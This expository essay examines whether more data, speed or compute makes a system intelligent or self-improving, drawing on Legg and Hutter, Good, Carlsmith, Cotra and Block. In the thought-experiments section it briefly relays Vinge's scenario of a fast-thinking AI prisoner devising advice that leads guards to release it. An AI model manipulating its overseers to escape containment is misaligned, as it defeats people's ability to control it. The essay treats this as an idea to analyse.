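# Whether Processing More Data Makes a System Intelligent or Able to Improve Itself

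## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people do by thinking. Computers have long been able to store, copy and calculate with more data than a person could get through in a lifetime, and newer hardware keeps widening the gap. Some forecasters treat that growth as growth in intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) attributed the optimism of the time to the belief that within 20 to 30 years a single computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain, and that software would not lag far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) doubted that software would keep up. He read the field's history as showing that software was the biggest bottleneck, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

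The idea that more processing makes a better mind takes three forms, which people often run together:

1. A system that processes more data than a person is more intelligent than a person.
2. Enough computation produces understanding.
3. Enough processing power lets a system improve itself.

The claim that intelligence "amounts to" processing is also ambiguous. It may mean that the two are identical, so whatever has more of one has more of the other. It may mean that processing is sufficient for intelligence, so enough processing always brings intelligence, even if the two differ. Or it may mean only that processing contributes to intelligence when other things, such as a suitable algorithm or a goal, are in place.

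These relations require different evidence. A single system that does a great deal of processing and has no intelligence refutes identity. Sufficiency is harder to refute, because a defender can always reply that the amount was too small. The sufficiency claim has little content until someone specifies how much processing would be enough, and of what kind. If the processing must be of the right kind, the amount alone is not sufficient. Contribution is much easier to support, because it requires only one case in which more processing gives better results with everything else held fixed.

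### Data, calculation and speed

"Processing power" can refer to several quantities. Throughput is the amount of data a system takes in or passes on per unit of time, in bits or bytes per second. Stored data is the amount it holds at one moment. Compute is the amount of calculation it does, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The rate of calculation is measured in FLOP per second. AI developers use compute to train a model (training compute), test research ideas (experiment compute) and run the finished model (inference compute). Speed is how quickly a system completes a given task, so a faster chip running the same program on the same input gives the same answer sooner.

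A system can process enormous amounts of data without any intelligence. A network switch, which connects the machines in a data centre, reads the destination address at the head of each packet of data, looks it up in a table and sends the packet out through the port listed there. Large switches do this at more than ten terabits (ten trillion bits) per second. A person who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would read about 42 gigabytes of text, at six bytes per word. At ten terabits per second, a switch forwards that much in about a thirtieth of a second. It would forward the same amount of random characters just as fast, because the body of a packet doesn't affect where the switch sends it.

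Storing data does not make a system intelligent either. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) considered an old definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed, and wondered whether it would make a library or the internet intelligent. They held that a system must also be able to use its knowledge for some purpose. Hutter's essay includes the limiting case of a library that contains every possible book, which has zero information content. To find a particular book in it, a reader would have to supply the whole text.

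A switch arguably passes data on without processing it in any interesting sense, but identity also fails if we measure processing by compute. A computer could multiply random numbers day and night and throw the products away. However much compute it used, it would be no nearer to solving any problem.

These examples also refute one version of sufficiency, that enough processing of any kind will do, but hardly anyone holds it. The serious version concerns computation used for learning or for searching for good actions, and a switch does neither. The switch also doesn't count against contribution, because a system that can learn may well learn more when it receives more data.

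### Two definitions of intelligence

To determine whether processing is sufficient for intelligence, or contributes to it, we need a definition of intelligence that does not already mention processing. Legg and Hutter based theirs on what expert definitions have in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. It takes turns with its environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The environment might be a game of chess or a coin-guessing contest, but the goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the total available in any environment is at most 1.

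The formal version is one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which Legg and Hutter measure by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and that meets the limit on total reward. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

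The weights represent Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on this rule. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although one polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the definition. Legg and Hutter also concede that no program can compute K exactly, so any actual test has to approximate it.

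Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the fast but narrow IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very simple learner. Deep Blue collects high reward in the chess environment and next to none elsewhere. The simple learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It repeats the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher because it can exploit elementary regularities in many environments. Other weightings would give the same order as long as chess received a small enough share of the weight, so the result does not depend much on the disputed weights.

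Speed alone does not raise an agent's score under this definition. The formula counts turns rather than seconds, so an agent that takes a year over each action scores the same as one that takes a microsecond, provided they choose the same actions. Internal efficiency does not matter either. Legg and Hutter say they would accept an absurdly large table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it succeeded across enough environments.

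François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the ARC tests of learning new tasks from few examples. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system learns new tasks relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it needs. On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task by supplying enough practice data or writing the solution into the program. Deep Blue again ranks low, but for another reason. Its engineers supplied the rules of chess and much of the knowledge of what makes a good position, and it could not learn draughts. Running it a thousand times faster would improve its chess but not its ability to learn new skills.

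The definitions differ on how to rate a machine that masters many tasks but needs a vast amount of practice for each. Legg and Hutter's formula penalises slow learning only by the reward missed during learning, and the environment may offer plenty more later. Chollet's measure lowers the machine's score for the practice itself. Sufficiency is therefore easier to defend under Legg and Hutter's definition. If more data and compute lead to success in almost every environment, that success counts as intelligence by their standard, regardless of how much data and compute it required.

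### Understanding

Testing the claim that enough computation produces understanding also requires distinguishing between senses of "understanding". In the behavioural sense, a system understands a subject if it performs as only someone who understood it could, by answering new questions and coping when the problem changes. Legg and Hutter take this view and call their approach "unabashedly functional". Understanding matters to them only to the extent that it measurably affects performance, and they find it unclear how one would even define an understanding that had no such effect.

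On the other reading, intelligence depends on how the system arrives at its answers. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could give all the right replies and still lack any real intelligence or understanding. Chalmers sets their objection aside for his own argument and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent. He also thinks that a system that duplicated both a person's internal computational structure and the person's outputs would duplicate the important internal aspects of the mind. That claim depends on structure, so it does not establish the same for a system that does as much computation, or a million times as much, arranged in some other way.

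Tests on unfamiliar problems provide evidence about the behavioural reading. To test the other reading, researchers have to look inside the system for a world model, which is an internal representation of the structure that produces the data, not just of surface patterns in the data.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The standard argument that machines will come to improve themselves is due to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With the intermediate steps that Chalmers makes explicit, it runs as follows:

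1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can and, since people designed it, better machines than itself.
4. Each of those machines could do the same in its turn.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

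Step 3 is a little hasty. The designers of such a machine would presumably be a large group with years to work, and a machine could surpass each member without surpassing the group. But the argument depends mostly on step 4, which assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis and sees several ways it could fail. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation is followed by 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that last case, self-improvement would continue forever without an explosion, because the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

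Good's premises include nothing about speed or quantity of data. His argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at every kind of intellectual work, including machine design, and how to get such a machine is a separate question. Good did not expect hardware alone to be enough. He wrote that the machine's designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. In a line collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy of routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. In another, he supposes that computer components will pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thinks it fairly probable that the machine will have to be "ultraparallel", or able to carry out very many operations at once. He did think throughput could help, and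 in an earlier piece Good (1962) remarked that machines able to communicate with one another could act as a single machine, an advantage over human committees, whose members rely on slow speech.

A separate argument, which Chalmers credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), does start from speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines take over the designing. After the first doubling, the same work takes them one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. This argument also assumes human-level designers at the start, and it shows only that machines would become faster. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

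### Self-improvement and acceleration

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The word "self" is also ambiguous, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that one has to settle where the system's boundaries lie. If a model writes new training code and a team of engineers decides which versions to keep, the system that improves itself is the model plus the engineers. The evaluator is whatever decides which versions to keep, whether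 a person, a test suite or another model.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to study self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Fully automating AI research is not enough to produce it, though they cite Good as someone who thought it was. Suppose machines do all the research and each doubling of their ability doubles the rate at which they work, but ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes a year and a half and the third takes two and a quarter years, so progress slows down even though the research is fully automated.

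Bottlenecks can have a similar effect. Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and if the compute for experiments stays fixed, more or smarter researchers may spend their time waiting for results. A shortage of good training data could also hold capabilities back. Whether progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of the feedback from one generation of systems to the next, and Cunningham and colleagues derive a mathematical condition for this. The definition requires only that human labour does not grow, not that research is fully automated, so a laboratory with a constant staff could meet it while people still did part of the research.

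## The human brain: how much data and computation it handles

The human brain is the usual standard for intelligence, so the amount it processes is a natural test of whether processing more data makes a system intelligent. One relevant quantity is the throughput of human behaviour, which psychologists have measured in bits per second since the 1950s. Another is the compute a machine would need to do what the brain does. Nobody can measure that directly, and estimates differ by factors of thousands or more.

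### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it, and arrived at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits settle a choice among 2^10, or 1,024. The rate of behaviour is the information in one second's actions:

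I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, which measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty left for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. That remainder is noise, such as typing errors, and is zero for someone who performs the task perfectly.

The main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

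2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The last factor is small because English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry nearly 5 bits and the typist would reach almost 50 bits per second. Typists depend on that predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. Meister put the result another way in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters.

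Rates are also low when people memorise information, so slow fingers do not explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so studying it means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement. A card-memory champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack, which contains 226 bits of information, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

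The figure of ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since rates for other tasks range from about 5, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. The rate for speech also depends on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with speech, cites about 39 bits per second for sounds and about 13 for words. Zheng and Meister accept that the figure of 39 still includes much of the redundancy of language.

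The senses gather data far faster than behaviour expresses it. A cone cell, one of the eye's receptors for colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has some 6 million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second per eye. The optic nerve carries 100 million or less because circuits in the retina have already compressed the image. Zheng and Meister round the sensory rate to a billion bits per second, divide it by ten bits per second for behaviour, and get a ratio of 100 million.

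A single cone cell has about 27 times the throughput of the person it belongs to, so throughput is not the same thing as intelligence. This is a better counterexample than a network switch because the cell and the person are the same organism. The figures also show how little data a person needs. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The 42 gigabytes of text that a lifelong reader could get through contain only about 5 gigabytes of information, at one bit per character.

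### What the critics count

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski argued for a higher figure in a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Counting keystrokes or words leaves out the stream of corrections that the nervous system must send to many muscles at once when a person stands, walks or recovers from a stumble.

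Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, calculates that human posture alone carries about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 major joints, allows each only 10 positions, and records them ten times a second. Choosing one of 10 positions takes 3.3 bits. The calculation overstates the information because it treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the one before, when limbs actually move smoothly. Measuring the angles more finely would raise the figure again. Zheng and Meister tie their measure to a task because there is otherwise no natural limit to how finely a movement can be divided. If the task is typing, for example, holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 adds no information, because the letter is the same.

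Both sides can be right because they are counting different things. Jiang (2026) illustrates the difference with a Rubik's cube in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. For each turn, the solver also positions the fingers, adjusts the grip and corrects by touch, but these movements don't add to the count as long as the same face turns. On this account, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people update their goals and choices. Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain without showing up in behaviour, since existing experiments measure only behaviour.

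People may also absorb far more than they can report. In response, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to lines whose angles varied by about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. Learning that narrower range takes log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. The calculation works for a simple statistic like the slant of lines, but it doesn't establish that learning to walk or to tell faces apart requires as little information.

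Even with these corrections, the figures don't support the idea that throughput is intelligence, since 465 bits per second is still less than two cone cells transmit. The corrections do limit what can be concluded about processing in general. A system can output few bits per second and still do an enormous amount of calculation for each one. An image-recognition program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories outputs only about 10 bits per picture, but one such program, EfficientNet-B2, performs about a billion floating-point operations to produce them.

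Zheng and Meister also cannot say what most of the brain's hardware is for. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many laboratory findings about simple decisions, and a fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and goals, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies, but people still pursue one train of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that having a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would narrow the gap, and that almost nothing is known about why people can't. Zheng and Meister speculate that the extra neurons reconfigure the brain thousands of times a day for small tasks, such as checking a mirror while driving.

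Zheng and Meister nevertheless predict that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Their measurements don't support that reason. By their own account, cognition is slow even though the brain has billions of fast neurons, and they do not know which arrangement of those neurons makes it intelligent. More computing power might let a machine run a mind faster, but someone would first have to work out which computations produce a mind.

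### Estimating the brain's compute

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to find out how powerful a computer would have to be. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, whose function resembles something robot vision programs already did. His calculation has four steps:

1. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, detecting edges and motion in each.
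2. It does so about ten times a second.
3. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain computes about as much as a cubic centimetre of retina, regardless of their functions. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the mid-1980s he had started from the same billion operations but scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10^13, a tenfold difference.

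Moravec cited Deep Blue as support for his estimate. He rated its chess hardware at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Its near-equal match with Kasparov would make sense if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate for the brain.

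In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the same approach to more parts of the brain. For example, a computer model of how people locate sounds needed about 10^11 calculations per second. The regions involved make up roughly a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. A similar calculation based on the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, gave about 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be safe, and allowed about 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^16 around 2020 and machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

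The most careful comparison of methods is *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks this could also cover learning, and that the brain's slower chemical signals would add little. Both assumptions could be wrong. One detailed model of a single neuron could imply about 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain.

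The functional method, which is Moravec's, produced a much wider spread here. Carlsmith objected that the retina not only detects edges and motion but also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Newer neural-network models of the retina need far more computation than Moravec allowed and imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain, while scaling up Moravec's own figure in different ways gives 10^12 to 10^15. Comparing image-recognition programs with a slice of the visual cortex gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, though Carlsmith called two of the inputs to that calculation "very made-up".

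The two remaining methods are less direct. One starts from the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information, which implies that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. The brain may not erase bits as computers do, so this is not a strict limit on it. The other method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. It gave figures from 10^14 or less up to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, though Carlsmith had not checked these.

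Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. The brain is evidence of how much compute is sufficient, but a better design might need less. The estimate also depends on software that Carlsmith thinks may be very hard to create.

### What happened when the hardware arrived

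Supercomputers have passed most of these estimates. The years below come from the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. The difference between an instruction and a floating-point operation is small compared with the gaps between the estimates.

| Estimate | Operations per second | First listed machine to pass it | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
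| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | A chess program drew a match with a world champion |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Driverless cars completed a desert course |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | Roadrunner, 2008 | Programs took dictation and filtered spam |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^17 | Summit, 2018 | Programs had beaten the best Go players, but language models struggled to keep a page of text coherent |

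None of these systems had anything like a person's range of abilities. If matching the brain's hardware were enough to match its abilities, general machine intelligence should have appeared somewhere in the right-hand column by 2018 at the latest, unless the computation required is above Carlsmith's preferred range.

Moravec would not have expected success in those years. He predicted in 1998 that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, and by his measure they were. But he expected their owners to use them for physics, because nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human being. He thought AI would have to wait until the same computing power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. That forecast has also held up fairly well. By Carlsmith's figures, a specialised chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP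 per second in 2020. By 2022, graphics cards for home computers came close to that speed for under $2,000.

The early machines may have failed only because nobody tried, and one later success allows a rough check. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs and persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. Its developers trained it for five or six days on two gaming cards, each capable of about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second. Even at full speed, the cards would have done less than 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Roadrunner could have done as much in about half an hour in 2008, but nobody knew what to run on it, and the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from first appeared in 2009. For this advance, the largest computers were powerful enough years before anyone combined the method with the data.

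The same episode suggests that cheap hardware helped. A university group could afford two gaming cards and use them to try an idea, see it fail and try another. Moravec had made a similar argument about the field's first decades. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and were shared among more groups. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and reading printed text, recognising speech and steering vehicles all began to work. Before 1990, chess progressed faster than other areas of AI because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines.

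In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether, if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, one could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If that seems absurd, the number of people trying out ideas must matter too. Compute, funding, researchers and digital data all grew together after 1990, so the history doesn't show how much each contributed. It is consistent with the successful methods having needed a large amount of computation, but it doesn't show that every possible method needs as much, and AlexNet's two graphics cards together ran at about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

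### From running a brain to training one

Hardware-parity forecasts also wrongly leave out the computation needed for training. A computer that can run a finished mind at the brain's speed may be far too weak to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing about 5 million games, each of which required running the program many times.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on training compute instead. In her 2020 draft report, she estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, and when someone could afford it. She used several biological anchors, which are quantities from nature that might be close to the computation needed for training. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for about a billion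 seconds, or 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. This figure covers only computation, not data, and a child learns from far less language than a language model does. The highest anchor was the computation done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. In between were estimates for training a neural network roughly the size of the brain. She assigned a probability to each anchor, projected cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets, and got a median date of about 2050.

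Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the compute needed to build an intelligent machine depends on the algorithm, which nobody had. In his view, brains and evolution use computation so differently that the amount they use is a poor guide to what such a machine would need. He compared the method to predicting that intelligent machines will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. Cotra's model did allow for algorithms to improve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky expected the decisive changes to come from new methods that no such rate would capture. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors more for setting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

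The objection is strongest against forecasts that turn one brain figure into one date. Cotra's report avoids this by spreading its probability over many hypotheses, but its lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so its median date depends heavily on the probability she gave each one. In 2022 she moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040, partly because she gave more weight to AI that could automate AI research, which might need less training than she had assumed.

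Developers have since tested the lowest anchor. Google's language model PaLM, announced in 2022, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in training, more than twice the lifetime figure. It could write computer code and explain jokes, which no program could do when Moravec made his estimate. But with the algorithms and data of 2022, that much computation did not produce a system that could take over the work of a competent adult.

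## Three thought experiments: a faster dog, a giant look-up table and the Chinese room

Thought experiments can test the sufficiency claim without specifying how much processing is enough. We can assume as much processing as anyone could want, then consider whether intelligence or understanding would follow. In the three experiments discussed here, a dog's mind runs faster, a machine has enough memory to store every conversation, and a man carries out a computer program by hand.

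### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected machines to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because hardware was improving steadily. He argued that people could not keep such a machine locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years of subjective time to devise advice that happened to lead to release. Vinge used the term "weakly superhuman" for a mind like the prisoner's, which is human in kind but very fast. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed, and he illustrated the difference with a sped-up dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would go through those thousand years in just under nine hours.

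Vinge left the question open. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, turned it into an argument against an intelligence explosion. Believers in an explosion point out that silicon is much faster than the brain and that its advantage doubles every two years or so. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, answered that a faster dog still wouldn't be likely to play chess. With the missing steps filled in, his argument runs:

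1. Running a mind faster changes how soon it has its thoughts, but not which thoughts it can have.
2. A dog's mind cannot work out how to play chess, however long it has.
3. So a dog's mind would not play chess at any speed.
4. So speed alone does not bring greater intelligence, and faster computers will not by themselves set off an intelligence explosion.

Walsh accepted that computing power helps, and wrote that it had let researchers train programs on bigger data sets. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that there would be runaway growth.

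The second premise is presumably true of dogs, but it isn't true of everything that computes. A program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would play perfect chess if it had enough time, although no practical computer could finish the search. Hutter notes that many AI programs produce better results the longer they run, but that on complicated problems, especially ones that involve learning, they tend to level off short of the best answer. Because a dog's mind levels off very early, the argument refutes the claim that speed is sufficient for every mind, but it doesn't show which machines are like the dog.

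The dog argument also starts from a mind that cannot do research, whereas forecasts of an intelligence explosion start from one that can. A scientist sped up a million times would finish a forty-year career in 21 minutes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. The distinction is close to Vinge's, and the dog example shows only that speed is no substitute for quality. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that brain emulation (running a copy of a brain's workings in software) further undermines the dog argument, presumably because the sped-up mind would be a person's.

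Speed might also improve quality indirectly. Vinge remarked that a dog's mind might achieve something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A dog can't do the rewiring, but a fast enough team of human-level researchers perhaps could. Chalmers describes how a speed explosion like Solomonoff's could combine with an intelligence explosion. Suppose that with every two years of its own work a machine designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Both speed and intelligence would then pass any limit within the same four years. The gains in intelligence come from the assumption that each generation can find another 10 per cent, and speed only determines how soon they arrive.

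Another of Walsh's arguments addresses that assumption. He distinguished the intelligence to do a task from the capacity to improve one's own intelligence at it. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but no speech recogniser had improved deep learning, which people had done with difficulty. People also find it easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general. This objection is stronger than the one about the dog because it applies to minds as capable as ours. It is weaker against a system whose task is AI research, since that system would be good at improving learning methods. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, had made very similar arguments a year before Walsh, and still leaned towards expecting an explosion.

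How much a fast mind gains also depends on the speed of everything around it. Hutter asks what happens if we speed up an agent, its environment or both. If both speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same. People living in a simulated world would not notice that their computer had doubled its speed, except that the world outside would seem slower. If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more information for each decision, like a manager whose slow colleagues start answering at once. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same few observations.

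A researcher who thought a million times faster than normal would be in that last position. A one-day experiment would seem to the researcher to take about 2,700 years. The speed would help much more in mathematics, where most of the work is thinking, than in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

Whether faster computation counts as more intelligence therefore depends on whether time is measured by an outside clock or by the agent's own. A faster agent achieves more in a calendar year, but its decisions may be no better than a slower agent's when each has the same amount of subjective time to think. Hutter's clearest example is noughts and crosses. The game has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, so a world containing only this game could have a speed explosion without any growth in intelligence. He also observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without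 being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms, not just faster.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The second thought experiment concerns memory rather than speed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour almost entirely by looking things up. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence that had grown out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under that definition, intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

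People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers who list all those in which one party's replies make sense. They might base the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types out the next line. When the judge responds, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. His argument is:

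1. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, this machine would be intelligent.
2. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply it gives.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, which depends in part on how a system produces its replies.

Block supports the second step with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white on one board and black on the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own ability. Block does not require a mind to work like ours. He would accept Martians with very different mental processes as intelligent, and also a machine that its designers had equipped to learn and solve problems. He excludes only processing that merely repeats what somebody else worked out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*,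 a later reply, agrees that the look-up table machine lacks intelligence but finds the evidence in its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes.

Legg and Hutter would accept such a table as intelligent if it succeeded across enough environments. How seriously to take that case depends partly on the table's size. Suppose each remark is a 20-word sentence. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of that length. He assumes that 10^15 of them are meaningful, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If the table stores one reply to every possible sequence of remarks by the judge, each further remark multiplies its size by 10^15.

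| Remarks by the judge | Replies in the table | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | About 120 million gigabytes, which large data centres could hold |
| 6 | 10^90 | More than the atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80 |
| 9 | 10^135 | More than the 10^122 bits that cosmology seems to allow for any observable process |
| 50 (about an hour) | 10^750 | |

Block's own figure for the hour is 10^1500, because he counts every sequence of 100 sentences, including all the alternative replies. The arbitrary assumption makes little difference to the conclusion. If all 10^30 grammatical sentences counted, the table would outgrow the number of atoms at the third remark instead of the sixth. Better hardware would hardly help. Multiplying memory by 10^15 takes about 50 doublings, so if memory doubled every two years, engineers would need about a century to extend the conversation by one remark.

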